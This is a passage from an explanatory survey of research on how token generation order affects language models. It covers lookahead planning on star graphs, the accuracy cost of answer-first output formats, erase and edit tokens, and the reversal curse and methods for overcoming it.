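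Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, compared a left-to-right model and a diffusion model built on the same 12-layer transformer. They counted how many graphs each model needed before it got more than 95% of the test paths entirely right in ten consecutive checks, stopping at 50 million graphs, 250 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan used. As the graphs grew, the number needed rose steeply for the left-to-right model and much more slowly for the diffusion model. Sometimes even 50 million were not enough for the left-to-right model. Larger networks of both kinds learned sooner, but the gap remained.

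The left-to-right model still reached near-perfect accuracy on most graphs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), which Nagarajan co-wrote, had stated that next-token training fails on this task even with sufficient data. The result seems to depend on which tokens the model learns to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan computed the loss only on the path, whereas Trainin and colleagues also trained the model to predict the graph description, as in ordinary pretraining. Without this, the left-to-right model failed even with 50 million graphs. Trainin and colleagues don't know why predicting the description helps. The shuffled list is partly predictable, because every node inside an arm appears in two edges, so learning to predict the list may teach a model to connect those edges.

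The diffusion model wrote the path backwards without being told to. It filled in one blank at a time, starting at the goal and working towards the centre, so that each step followed a single edge. In another test, the graph branched at both ends and the question named a node in the middle of the path. The model started from the middle and filled in the path in both directions.

This strategy works best when the model fills in only one or two blanks at a time. On graphs with two arms of 20 nodes, the average accuracy per node was 99.96% with one blank at a time and 99.6% with two, but only 75.6% with four and 35.6% with eight. When the model had to write a ten-node path in two blocks of five, it filled in the first block from left to right, because the end of the path was not yet available. It filled in the second block mostly backwards.

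To check that generation order explained the difference, Trainin and colleagues gave both models the same steps to learn. Both models wrote the path from goal to start in one version, predicted only the difficult first node in another, and were given that node in the question in another. The two models needed about the same number of examples in each version. The diffusion model is therefore no better at lookahead, and the researchers describe its method as a shortcut. On the original task, the diffusion model's accuracy rose in a single jump during training. The left-to-right model's accuracy jumped at the same point, stayed level for a long time and then jumped again. Trainin and colleagues interpret the first jump as learning to follow single edges and the second as learning to combine them.

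*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found a similar contrast on graphs with five arms of five nodes. The left-to-right model did no better than guessing, while a standard masked diffusion model reached nearly perfect accuracy. The model had a reliable signal to learn from only when it filled in the path in reverse order.

It is less clear how much this matters for full-sized language models. Trainin and colleagues also compared released models, without any further training, on three planning tests. Diffusion models did better at Sudoku and at Countdown, a puzzle where the player reaches a target number by arithmetic. But in trip planning, DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model derived from Google's Gemma 4, did much worse than the others, and its answers often did not fit the format the grading program expected. The models differ in size and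 training, so these scores don't show how much of the difference comes from generation order.

### Copying part of the path in advance

A left-to-right model can also learn to look ahead if some later nodes come early in its training text. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, copied a section of the path and inserted it between two special markers after the start node. For the path 7 5 8 4 2, the training text might be 7 (8 4) 5 8 4 2, where the brackets stand for the markers. The copied section never includes the 5, because the model could use it to find the rest of the path by copying edges. Half of the training examples contained a copied section.

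The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 200,000 graphs. Without the copied sections, it scored 50% on graphs with two arms of five nodes, 20% with five arms and 5% with 20 arms, the same as guessing. With the copied sections, it scored 100% on all three. It scored this even when it wrote the path directly, without first producing a section of its own, so it had learned to look ahead internally.

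With two arms of ten nodes, accuracy stayed at about 50% when the model answered directly. It rose to 91% when the model first wrote a later section of the path as a scratchpad and then gave the full answer. This worked well only if the copied sections had varied in position and length during training. When the model copied a fixed section, accuracy was 57%. The method fits Frydenlund's account, since predicting the 8 straight after the 7 is a shorter version of the original problem.

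Model size also mattered. With ordinary training, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama learned the graphs with two or five arms of five nodes each, but it did no better than chance with 20 arms or with arms of ten nodes. With the copied sections, it solved all four kinds of graph perfectly. Bachmann and Nagarajan had noted that they had not tested models this large.

The benefits outside path-finding were smaller. On the harder graph problem of finding groups of nodes that can all reach one another, accuracy on the largest graphs rose from 27% to 51%. The team also trained a model on children's stories with sentences copied from later in the text. When the user specified a later sentence, GPT-4, as judge, preferred this model's story 76.5% of the time over one from an ordinary model prompted with examples. Without a specified sentence, it preferred the specially trained model's stories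 to the ordinary model's only 40% of the time.

### Swapping the start and the goal

A user can also ask a pretrained model to plan backwards, without any extra training. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (Ren, Ichter and Majumdar, 2024) tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded. The model had to find the shortest path through a random graph, turn one list of numbers into another with a fixed set of operations, or rearrange stacks of coloured blocks. It generally did better in a given direction when a standard search algorithm needed fewer steps in that direction. But it did worse overall when told to plan from the goal to the start than when it planned forwards.

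The researchers then had the model restate the problem with the start and the goal swapped, plan forwards, and reverse the plan. In the tiny graph, the edges 7 3, 3 9, 7 5 and 5 2 become 3 7, 9 3, 5 7 and 2 5, and the model has to get from 2 to 7. It writes 2 5 7 and reverses this to 7 5 2. For each problem, the model produced up to six candidate plans and checked them itself before choosing one. The table shows some of the success rates, in per cent, each measured over 200 problems. In the last column, the model chose at random for each attempt whether to plan on the original or the swapped problem.

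| Problem | Forward | Told to plan backward | Swapped | Original and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way graph, 12 nodes | 82.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 93.5 |
| One-way graph, 12 nodes | 62.5 | 29.0 | 67.0 | 80.0 |
| Number lists (shift, reverse, swap) | 50.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Coloured blocks | 39.5 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 48.5 |

Swapping the start and the goal brought backward planning up to roughly the level of forward planning. Planning in both directions beat forward planning alone by 0.5 to 17.5 percentage points across the ten settings. Part of the gain came from having more distinct plans to choose from.

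Ren and colleagues suspect that the model plans poorly backward because of left-to-right generation and its training data. The format of the graphs may also contribute. The prompt lists the nodes that each node leads to, so in a one-way graph the model has to search the whole list to find the nodes that lead to the goal. This could explain why planning backward lowered the score by 33.5 points on the one-way graph in the table and by 8 on the two-way graph. Swapping the problem makes the model rewrite the list first, so that it can look up each step directly.

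The method only works if every step can be reversed. For example, putting the yellow block on the red one can be reversed by taking it off, but many real plans include steps that can't be undone.

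## Giving the answer before the reasoning

In the path-star task, the shape of the graph makes the first choice hard. A user can create the same difficulty in an easy problem by asking for the answer before the working, as many everyday formats do. The pyramid principle, a rule for business writing, puts a report's conclusion before its arguments. In JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data as named fields, an invoice template may put the total before the items. A decoder-only model fills in the fields in the template's order, so it has to write the total before any of the amounts that make it up.

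Suppose a customer buys 14 notebooks at €7 each and 26 pens at €3 each. A model that works first can write

14 × 7 = 98, 26 × 3 = 78, 98 + 78 = 176

with one small calculation at each step. With the total first, the output should be

`{"total": 176, "notebooks": 98, "pens": 78}`

Before it writes the total, the model has to do both multiplications and the addition inside its layers, including the carry that makes the total 176 rather than 166. As with long sums, the model can read every number in the question, but the products 98 and 78 have not been written yet. If the model writes 166, the mistake stays in the output. It may then write 98 and 78 correctly, leaving a total that doesn't match, or it may write 68 for the pens to make the sum equal 166.

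### What the answer-first order costs

*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, January 2026) measured this effect in three models of similar size. Qwen2.5-7B writes from left to right, while LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B are masked diffusion models. Dream, unlike LLaDA, began as a left-to-right model. One prompt asked for the reasoning and then the answer, and the other told the model to begin with "Answer:" and a number, then explain.

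With the answer first, Qwen lost between 22% and 67% of its accuracy, depending on the test, and solved only about 23% of the word problems in GSM8K. LLaDA lost about 4% of its accuracy on GSM8K and at most 14% in the main comparison. Dream fell in between, losing 46% on GSM8K, 11% on the competition problems of Math500 and 16% on a new test called ReasonOrderQA. Yu and colleagues suggest that Dream kept some of the behavior of the left-to-right model it came from.

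The team built ReasonOrderQA to control how hard the problems are. Each of its 1,000 problems hides a few numbers in about 1,000 tokens of filler, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42". The model has to find the numbers and put them into a formula, which ranges from X + Y + Z at the easiest level to (X − Y × Z) × W at the hardest. The researchers also varied the rule for choosing which blank LLaDA fills next. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

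| Model and filling rule | Reasoning first | Answer first | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8 | 29.4 | 68% |
| LLaDA, most confident token first (default) | 69.0 | 57.3 | 17% |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1 | 51.1 | 15% |
| LLaDA, forced left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 | 26% |

LLaDA's default loss in this table is slightly above the 14% maximum that Yu and colleagues give elsewhere. They call a model order-robust if its accuracy changes little when the order changes, even if that accuracy is low. Qwen did much better than LLaDA when it could reason first, so Qwen with the reasoning first is the better choice for a user who can choose the order. LLaDA has the advantage only when the answer has to come first and the model can't work it out beforehand, and even then the advantage can be small. On Math500, LLaDA got about 20% right in either order, while Qwen got about 15% right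 with the answer first.

### How a diffusion model can leave the answer until later

By default, LLaDA's sampling program fills in the blank where the model is most confident, as measured by the probability of its most likely token. In the invoice, it could fill in 98 and 78 further down before filling in the total, 176.

The order in which a model fills in its answer can matter a great deal. In Sudoku, some cells follow directly from the digits already in the grid and others don't. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) found that a suitable rule for choosing the next cell raised the share of puzzles that trained diffusion models solved from under 7% to about 90%.

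Yu and colleagues gave LLaDA 256 tokens to fill in over 256 steps and recorded the step by which its whole answer had appeared. Its average confidence in the answer was about 0.99 on the easiest formula and about 0.55 on the hardest, where the answer appeared later.

| Formula | Forced left to right | Most confident first |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | step 10.0 | step 10.1 |
| X + Y − Z | step 10.1 | step 12.8 |
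| (X + Y) × Z | step 11.9 | step 63.1 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | step 13.4 | step 203.1 |

LLaDA clearly answers harder problems later, but the delay doesn't ensure that the answers are right. At the hardest level it solved only 1 of 109 problems, and that correct answer appeared earlier than the wrong ones did on average. The third level gives better evidence that waiting helps, since accuracy rose from about 25% at step 20 to about 35% at the end.

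At the second level, accuracy stopped improving early, at about 55%. LLaDA fixed its answer around step 13, but its predictions for the list of hidden numbers used to calculate that answer became reliable only around step 49. Yu and colleagues explain that the program can put tokens in a useful order only if some are clearly harder than others, and X + Y − Z seems about as easy for the model to compute as X, Y and Z are to copy.

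When the team raised the limit from 64 tokens to 256, the predicted list of numbers took 20 to 87 steps to become reliable, up from 4 to 11, and the answers were less accurate. Hard problems need long working, so this limits the method's usefulness on them.

The confidence rule also can't be the only reason for LLaDA's robustness, because its relative loss of accuracy was no larger when it filled in blanks at random than when it used the default. LLaDA scored 47.2% with the answer first even when the program forced it to write from left to right, against Qwen's 29.4%. Because LLaDA has no causal mask, the blanks after the answer may give it room to work out the answer, much as blank scratch tokens did in the task of restoring a shuffled list.

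### When the answer comes early anyway

In August 2026, Yeom, Sok and colleagues reported a result in *Answer First, Reason Later* that seems to contradict the January one. They found that diffusion models often fill in the answer first, even when the layout puts the reasoning before it, as is usual. With 512 tokens for each competition problem from MATH-500, LLaDA-8B fixed its answer before the middle token of its reasoning in 73.9% of responses. The answer was typically final 23% of the way through generation, and the middle token of the reasoning at 50%. The model therefore writes the rest of its reasoning around an answer that it can't correct.

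The researchers then changed the program so that it could fill in only blanks within a 16-position window of the first remaining one. This made the model work roughly from left to right, and its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 35.6%. The gain depended on how much room the model had.

| Tokens available | Share of reasoning written after the answer, unrestricted | Gain from the window (percentage points) |
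|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 9.3 |
| 512 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 768 | 46% | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 |

When the output length was short, LLaDA tended to fix an answer early and then fill in the remaining space. With 1,024 tokens, it usually did most of its reasoning first, so the window made little difference.

Telling the model to reason can make the problem worse. On 1,069 questions from GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share of responses in which LLaDA fixed the answer first from 15.9% to 24.5%, and accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.3%. The window raised accuracy to 82.5% without the instruction and 83.2% with it. Without the instruction, the window corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers that LLaDA had fixed early, but only 16.4% of its other wrong answers.

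These comparisons don't prove that the early answer caused the mistakes, because the problems in the two groups may differ in other ways. Yeom and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test on 640 multiple-choice questions. They gave each model 280 blanks for reasoning followed by one for the letter of the answer, and blocked the answer blank until about halfway through generation. As a control, they instead blocked a reasoning blank that the model would have filled at about the same time as the answer. LLaDA-8B scored 86.7% with no delay, 87.5% with the control and 90.0% with the answer delayed. Dream scored 55.3%, 55.8% and 69.7%.

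In this layout, Dream filled in the answer within the first 1% of the process, whereas on MATH-500 it did nearly all its reasoning before answering. LLaDA also answered much earlier than usual. The questions changed along with the layout, so it is unclear how much the reserved blank contributed. If the blank did contribute, a JSON template with a ready-made answer field could have the same effect. The window made no measurable difference in two tests of writing Python functions, where no single token holds the answer.

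The January and August results are consistent because a model can be confident in a wrong answer. A sampling program that fills in the token the model is most confident about will delay an answer only if the model is unsure of it. The step-203 result came from a formula with two multiplications of numbers up to 100, where no guess looks likely. In a word problem, a plausible number may get a high probability long before the working is complete, and the program then commits to it whether or not it is correct.

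LLaDA's timings on ordinary mathematics are similar in the two studies. In the January experiments, its answers to the harder Math500 problems appeared around step 70 of 256, a little over a quarter of the way through, even though the prompt asked for them first. In August, they became final a little under a quarter of the way through, though the prompt asked for them last. LLaDA may lose little when the answer moves to the front partly because it often fixes the answer early in either layout. Dream's results support this explanation. It usually reasons before answering when the layout allows, and it lost far more than LLaDA on GSM8K when the answer had to come first. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

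### Putting the reasoning first and reordering afterwards

For an ordinary model, the simplest remedy is to ask for the analysis first and the summary second, then have a program move the summary to the top. JSON output doesn't need this reordering, because the receiving program looks up each field by name. The developer only has to put the reasoning field before the answer field in the schema, which describes the fields the output must contain.

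Putting the reasoning field first works only if the software around the model keeps the fields in that order. OpenAI promises this in its documentation, according to a developer's post on Google's forum, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?* Google's Gemini service used to sort the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning" regardless of the developer's chosen order. In another thread, *Output order in structured outputs*, a developer who tried Gemini with prompts from a working product wrote that the sorting "totally wrecks the output". Others avoided the problem by renaming the reasoning field "a_reasoning". Google announced in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* that the service now keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

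A reasoning field doesn't recover all the lost accuracy, however. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models with JSON and three other formats, all with the reasoning before the answer. The models were still generally less accurate than when they replied in free form. One remedy the paper tested was to have the model answer freely, then rewrite its answer in the required format in a second call. The other was to have it write hidden reasoning before the formatted reply. The table shows the change in accuracy on 500 competition problems, in percentage points, compared with a free-form answer. For the last column, the free-form answer also came after hidden reasoning.

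| Model | Formatted reply | Free answer, then reformatted | Hidden reasoning, then formatted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −7 | +2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −8 | −1 | +1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −7 | +1 | 0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −6 | +1 | 0 |

Models seem to lose accuracy because they write out less reasoning when they have to answer in a set format. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-form ones, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most. Most of the loss appeared when the prompt merely asked for the format, and software that forces valid JSON by blocking invalid tokens added little to it.

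A reasoning-first template can fail, as it did for GPT-5.4-nano when software forced the model to produce valid XML, another format with labelled fields. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and did no calculation, and its mathematics score fell by 59 points. Without that software, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast all lost almost nothing.

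A template can also keep a model from answering too early. In free-form replies to logic puzzles, Nemotron 3 Nano tended to fill in a table before working through the clues, so one wrong cell led to others. When a JSON template made it reason in a separate field first, its score rose by 6 to 8 points.

### Hidden reasoning as a draft

Reasoning models write their scratchpad in a part of the output that the user normally doesn't see. In the invoice problem, such a model can work out 176 there and then only has to copy it into the total field. The blog post *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* sets out the argument that field order should therefore matter much less to these models.

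Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick's results support this for mathematics, where hidden reasoning removed nearly all the loss from the format. Across mathematics, science and logic, hidden reasoning significantly improved 43 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, by 9.2 points on average, but made 11 worse. Reformatting in a second call improved 42, by 6.8 points on average, and made only 2 worse. Hidden reasoning didn't help with writing. When the researchers asked for a text in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, Qwen3 32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points without hidden reasoning and by 8.4 with it. Only the second call recovered most of that loss.

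Other studies have compared direct answers with answers after hidden reasoning, without changing the printed order. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) had models sort astronomical observations into five classes. Hidden reasoning raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 by 7 to 12 points. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, it raised GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on questions about what people mean in social situations, but lowered its scores in several other categories. *BrainBench* suggests that further reasoning led the model to abandon correct first answers.

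Visible reasoning before the answer also helped some models and hurt others in *PRISM-Bench* (2025), where models had to find the first mistake in a worked solution to a visual puzzle. Sometimes a model ran out of space before giving its answer. These tests measure the effect of extra reasoning. A study would have to vary both the layout and the reasoning to measure how much hidden reasoning makes up for the loss from putting the answer first.

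Two studies come closer to that, both using the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with hidden reasoning turned off. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials when a ten-line prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result. Jo then put the same instruction into the prompt of an interview-coaching product, which had more than 60 lines and included advice such as "Lead with specifics". The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

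Jo attributes the failures to the model giving its answer before its reasoning. In one reply, the model wrote "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. With the second profile, five replies mentioned this requirement but didn't recommend driving, which fits Jo's explanation. But with the first profile, no reply mentioned the requirement, so most of those failures can't come from answering too soon and finding the right reason afterwards. The long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, any of which could have distracted the model.

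In July 2026, Jo's *Committed Before Reasoning* tested Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, on the same question with hidden reasoning both on and off. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 trials. With hidden reasoning on, it was still wrong in 85% to 100% of the sampled trials, depending on the prompt. In one trial, the model considered in its hidden reasoning that the car might already be near the car wash, then moved on without settling whether it was.

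An early run seemed to show that hidden reasoning helped, but only because a 1,024-token limit cut off many trials before the model gave a visible answer. The benefit disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096. Nine of the ten correct answers did come with hidden reasoning, so it may have helped occasionally. Jo also used a second model trained to answer questions about another network's internal activity. Just before the visible recommendation, its reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 trials, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. Those 15 included five of the six trials that ended with "drive". The sample is small, but it suggests that Qwen already favoured the wrong answer and that further reasoning only sometimes changed it. A draft removes the need to answer early, but the model still has to reason correctly in it.

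### Taking back what the model has written

These remedies all keep the model from writing the answer too early, but another approach lets it withdraw tokens it has already written. *Non-Monotonic Autoregressive Sequence Model* (ICML 2026) introduces N-MARS, a method that gives an ordinary left-to-right model an erase token, which withdraws the token just before it. If each digit is one token, a model that starts the total with 1 and 6 can produce the erase token and continue with 7 and 6, leaving 176.

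The model has to learn when to erase, because ordinary training text contains no erasures. The researchers first find places where the model's output departs from a correct reference text. From these they build training sequences that contain the wrong token, the erase token and then the correct continuation. Next comes masked fine-tuning, in which the model reads the wrong tokens as context but receives no training signal to produce them, because otherwise it would learn to make mistakes in order to correct them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards corrections that improve the result and penalises those that don't. The paper reports that theoretical analysis and experiments support the method.

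An erase token that removes only the preceding token works well for mistakes the model notices immediately. If the model notices that the total is wrong only after listing the items, it has to erase the whole list to correct it. *Reviser* (2026) instead trains a model to generate editing actions. At each step, the model can insert a token, delete the token to the left of a cursor, move the cursor by a power of two, or stop. Moving back 100 tokens takes three moves, of 64, 32 and 4. In the invoice, the model could write the items first, then move back to the empty total field and insert 176. Each action takes as much computation as an ordinary token, and Reviser needed 1.2 to 1.5 actions per token in the final text.

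*AutoIndexer* (Ishida, Luong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cursor with special tokens that open and close an edit, so the model can insert, replace or delete text anywhere in its earlier output. To make training examples, the researchers damage correct texts with a chain of random edits, and the model learns to undo them one at a time. The trained model could revise its own text and did about as well as before on standard language-model benchmarks.

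## Recalling facts in the opposite direction

The reversal curse originates in training, unlike the earlier cases, where the prompt contained everything the model needed and the difficulty came from the order in which it had to write its answer. A model that has learned from its training text that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer may be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The causal mask hides nothing the model needs to answer, because the question comes first. The fact is stored in the model's weights, but the model can retrieve it only when given Cruise's name.

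Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They write "A is B" for any fact stated with A first, and "B is A" for the same fact stated with B first. The reversed statement may need a different word, such as "son" in place of "mother".

### Invented facts and real celebrities

To control what a model had read, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They divided the facts into three groups of 30. The name always came first in one group, and the description in another. The third group's facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that facts can be reversed. Each fact was paraphrased 30 times in each order used for its group, which made 3,600 short documents.

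The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents and tested it on the first two groups with new wording. The table shows how often, in per cent, the largest version (175 billion parameters) gave the exact answer.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. In the opposite order, when given a description, all four sizes of GPT-3 tested assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Changing the training settings, switching to Llama, and using a larger dataset didn't help.

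The same models could reverse a fact in their prompt. Given a statement in one order and asked for it in the other, GPT-3 was right 97% to 100% of the time, even in its smallest version, which has 350 million parameters. The models can therefore reverse facts, but not those that appeared only in their training data.

Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect with facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked GPT-4 for a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. The second question covered only pairs GPT-4 had got right in the other direction, so the gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%.

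This evidence is weaker than the first experiment's, because the researchers didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on. OpenAI may also have trained the model to avoid revealing information about private people. However, the original Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Berglund and colleagues suspect that text about a celebrity's family rarely mentions the parent first.

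### A one-way training signal

A model trained to predict the next token can learn a fact in one direction without learning it in the other. In the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the model has to predict "Mary" with "Tom Cruise" already in its context, so training strengthens the step from the son to the mother. The model never has to produce "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", because the mother's name hasn't appeared when it predicts "Tom", and the token after "Pfeiffer" is a full stop.

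A training step on "A is B" could in principle store the fact in a form that also lets the model recall A from B. But Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, not on whether the model will later have to predict A from B.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, analyse the reversal curse in a single-layer transformer, building on an earlier proof. Let Y(B, A) be the weight that token A in the context gives to B as the next token. Training on the sequence "A B" raises Y(B, A) and lowers Y(C, A) for every other token C. It doesn't change any weight of the form Y(·, B), because B is never in the context when the model makes its prediction. If all the weights start at zero, the probability of B after A approaches 1, while the probability of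 A after B stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary, or about 0.00002 with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

A real model has many layers and starts with pretrained weights, so the proof doesn't directly apply to one, but its result matches the finding that GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. By the same reasoning, a model trained only from right to left should have the opposite weakness.

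### Which tokens the model learns to predict from which

Kitouni and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one case of a broader problem, the factorization curse. By the chain rule, the probability of a two-token text can be written in two ways:

p(A) × p(B | A) = p(B) × p(A | B)

Left-to-right training teaches a model only the two factors on the left and does not force its estimates of the factors on the right to agree with them. A model suffers from the factorization curse if the probability it gives to a text changes when it predicts the tokens in a different order from the one used in training.

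The same problem can arise in cases that don't look like reversing a sentence. Suppose a model learns a database of footballers in which each entry gives the player's name first, then their position and nationality. The model might reproduce every entry perfectly and still invent a name when a user asks for a player with a given position and nationality, because training never required it to predict a name from those details.

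The theory also implies that some obvious remedies should fail. One is to add a copy of each text with all its tokens reversed. The model then learns to write "Cruise Tom" after the mother's name, but a normal answer needs "Tom Cruise". The copy would have to swap the two names while keeping the words within each name in order. Another is to train a model to fill in blanks, with a fixed share of the tokens blanked out, such as the 15% or so used for BERT, an older Google model. A long name is then rarely blanked out completely, so the model can usually see part of the answer when it fills in the rest.

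If the share of blanks varies at random, as in masked diffusion models, the model is trained to predict any part of the text from any other part. Kitouni and colleagues compared the methods on made-up key-value pairs, in which each key and value had several tokens. The models trained on all the pairs and some of the questions, and the table shows their percentage accuracy on the remaining questions.

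| Training | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100 | 0 |
| Left to right, plus copies with all tokens reversed | 100 | 0 |
| Filling in blanks, fixed share | 21 | 22 |
| Filling in blanks, varying share | 100 | 100 |

A model that learns to reverse everything would also make mistakes, since "Alice likes Bob" doesn't mean that Bob likes Alice. The team therefore tested chains of three items, in which a question about the middle item has a different answer in each direction. A left-to-right model trained on copies with the items in reverse order confused the two directions in 44% of cases. When special tokens marked the reversed passages, it got everything right. The model trained with a varying share of blanks made no such mistakes, even without the markers.

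On a harder test with 10,000 invented biographies, the models had to recall a person's full name from a birth date. Models trained left to right scored 0%, with or without the reversed copies, while those trained with a varying share of blanks scored 68%. Their accuracy in this direction kept improving long after it had reached 100% in the other, possibly because the useful pattern of blanks is so rare. Models trained this way also solved the star graph.

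Earlier work had pointed to the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

### Training on reversed text

Training on reversed text can help a model recall facts in the opposite direction if the reversal keeps names intact. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained left-to-right models on every text twice, once in normal order and once reversed. They describe the reversed text as a second language that the model can easily tell apart from the first.

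They compared several kinds of reversal. Reversing the words of "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" gives "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise". A second version detects names first and keeps their words in order, which gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise". A third version, which needs no name detector, cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses their order, with a marker between them.

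To test these, the researchers paired invented names made of code words. The training data contained all the pairs in one direction and half of them in the other, and the models had to supply the missing half. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent.

| Training text | Names of 2 words | Names of 3 words | Names of 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plus reversed words | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
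| Plus reversed text, names intact | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Plus reversed chunks of up to 3 words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
| Plus reversed chunks of up to 5 words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The first row again shows that seeing other facts in both orders doesn't teach a left-to-right model to reverse a new one. The random chunks worked fully only when they were long enough to contain a whole name.

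The results on 100,000 invented biographies show that a model's recall depends closely on the exact form of the training text. When the models had to give a person's full name from six biographical details, reversing the words in the training text left accuracy at 0%, while reversing the text but keeping names intact raised it to 99.0%. When they had to give only the last name, accuracy was 99.3% with reversed words and 0.3% with intact names. A model that has learned "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as a unit has to write "Mary Lee" before it can write "Pfeiffer". When the models were given only a birth date, accuracy on the full name stayed at 0% even with names intact, because the name detector treated a date as three separate items, so the reversal scrambled it.

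Golovneva and colleagues also tried the method in pretraining. They trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens in normal order. They trained another on half of that text in both directions, so that both models trained for the same number of tokens. The reversed text mostly had its words in reverse order, with names kept intact in 5% of it. Without any fine-tuning, the first model named the celebrity child of a given parent within ten attempts 3.9% of the time, and the second 10.4%. In the easier direction, from celebrity to parent, the two were almost equal, at 3.9% and 3.8%. The improvement is small in absolute terms, as expected from such a small model. Reversing also doubles the computation per text, so it makes most sense when text is scarcer than computing power.

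### The identity bridge

All these methods show the model each fact in both directions in some form. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by adding statements that carry no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

They prove that this works in a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. The proof relies on a known tendency of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to settle on the simplest table of weights that fits the data. "Simplest" here means having the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A stripped-down example with one couple shows the idea. Let the rows stand for the person in the question and the columns for the person in the answer:

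| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bob** | x | 1 |

The training data sets three entries of the table to 1: Alice leads to Alice, Alice leads to Bob (her husband), and Bob leads to Bob. It leaves open the fourth entry, x, which leads from Bob back to Alice. The table's nuclear norm is √5 (about 2.24) at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1. The simplest table, measured by nuclear norm, therefore contains the reversed fact, although no training example stated it. Without the two identity statements, nothing would favour Alice over anyone else as Bob's wife.

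In a real language model, the plain version failed. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 couples made up of randomly paired names. When the extra data had the form "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts. It did learn when the team reworded the data as follows:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
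- The name of Bob is Bob.

The test question was "The wife of Bob is?" In this wording, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name, and the model has learned who the wife of the first is. To answer, it has to apply that fact to the second. Similarly, a model that learns that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese can infer that another person who lives in Japan also speaks Japanese.

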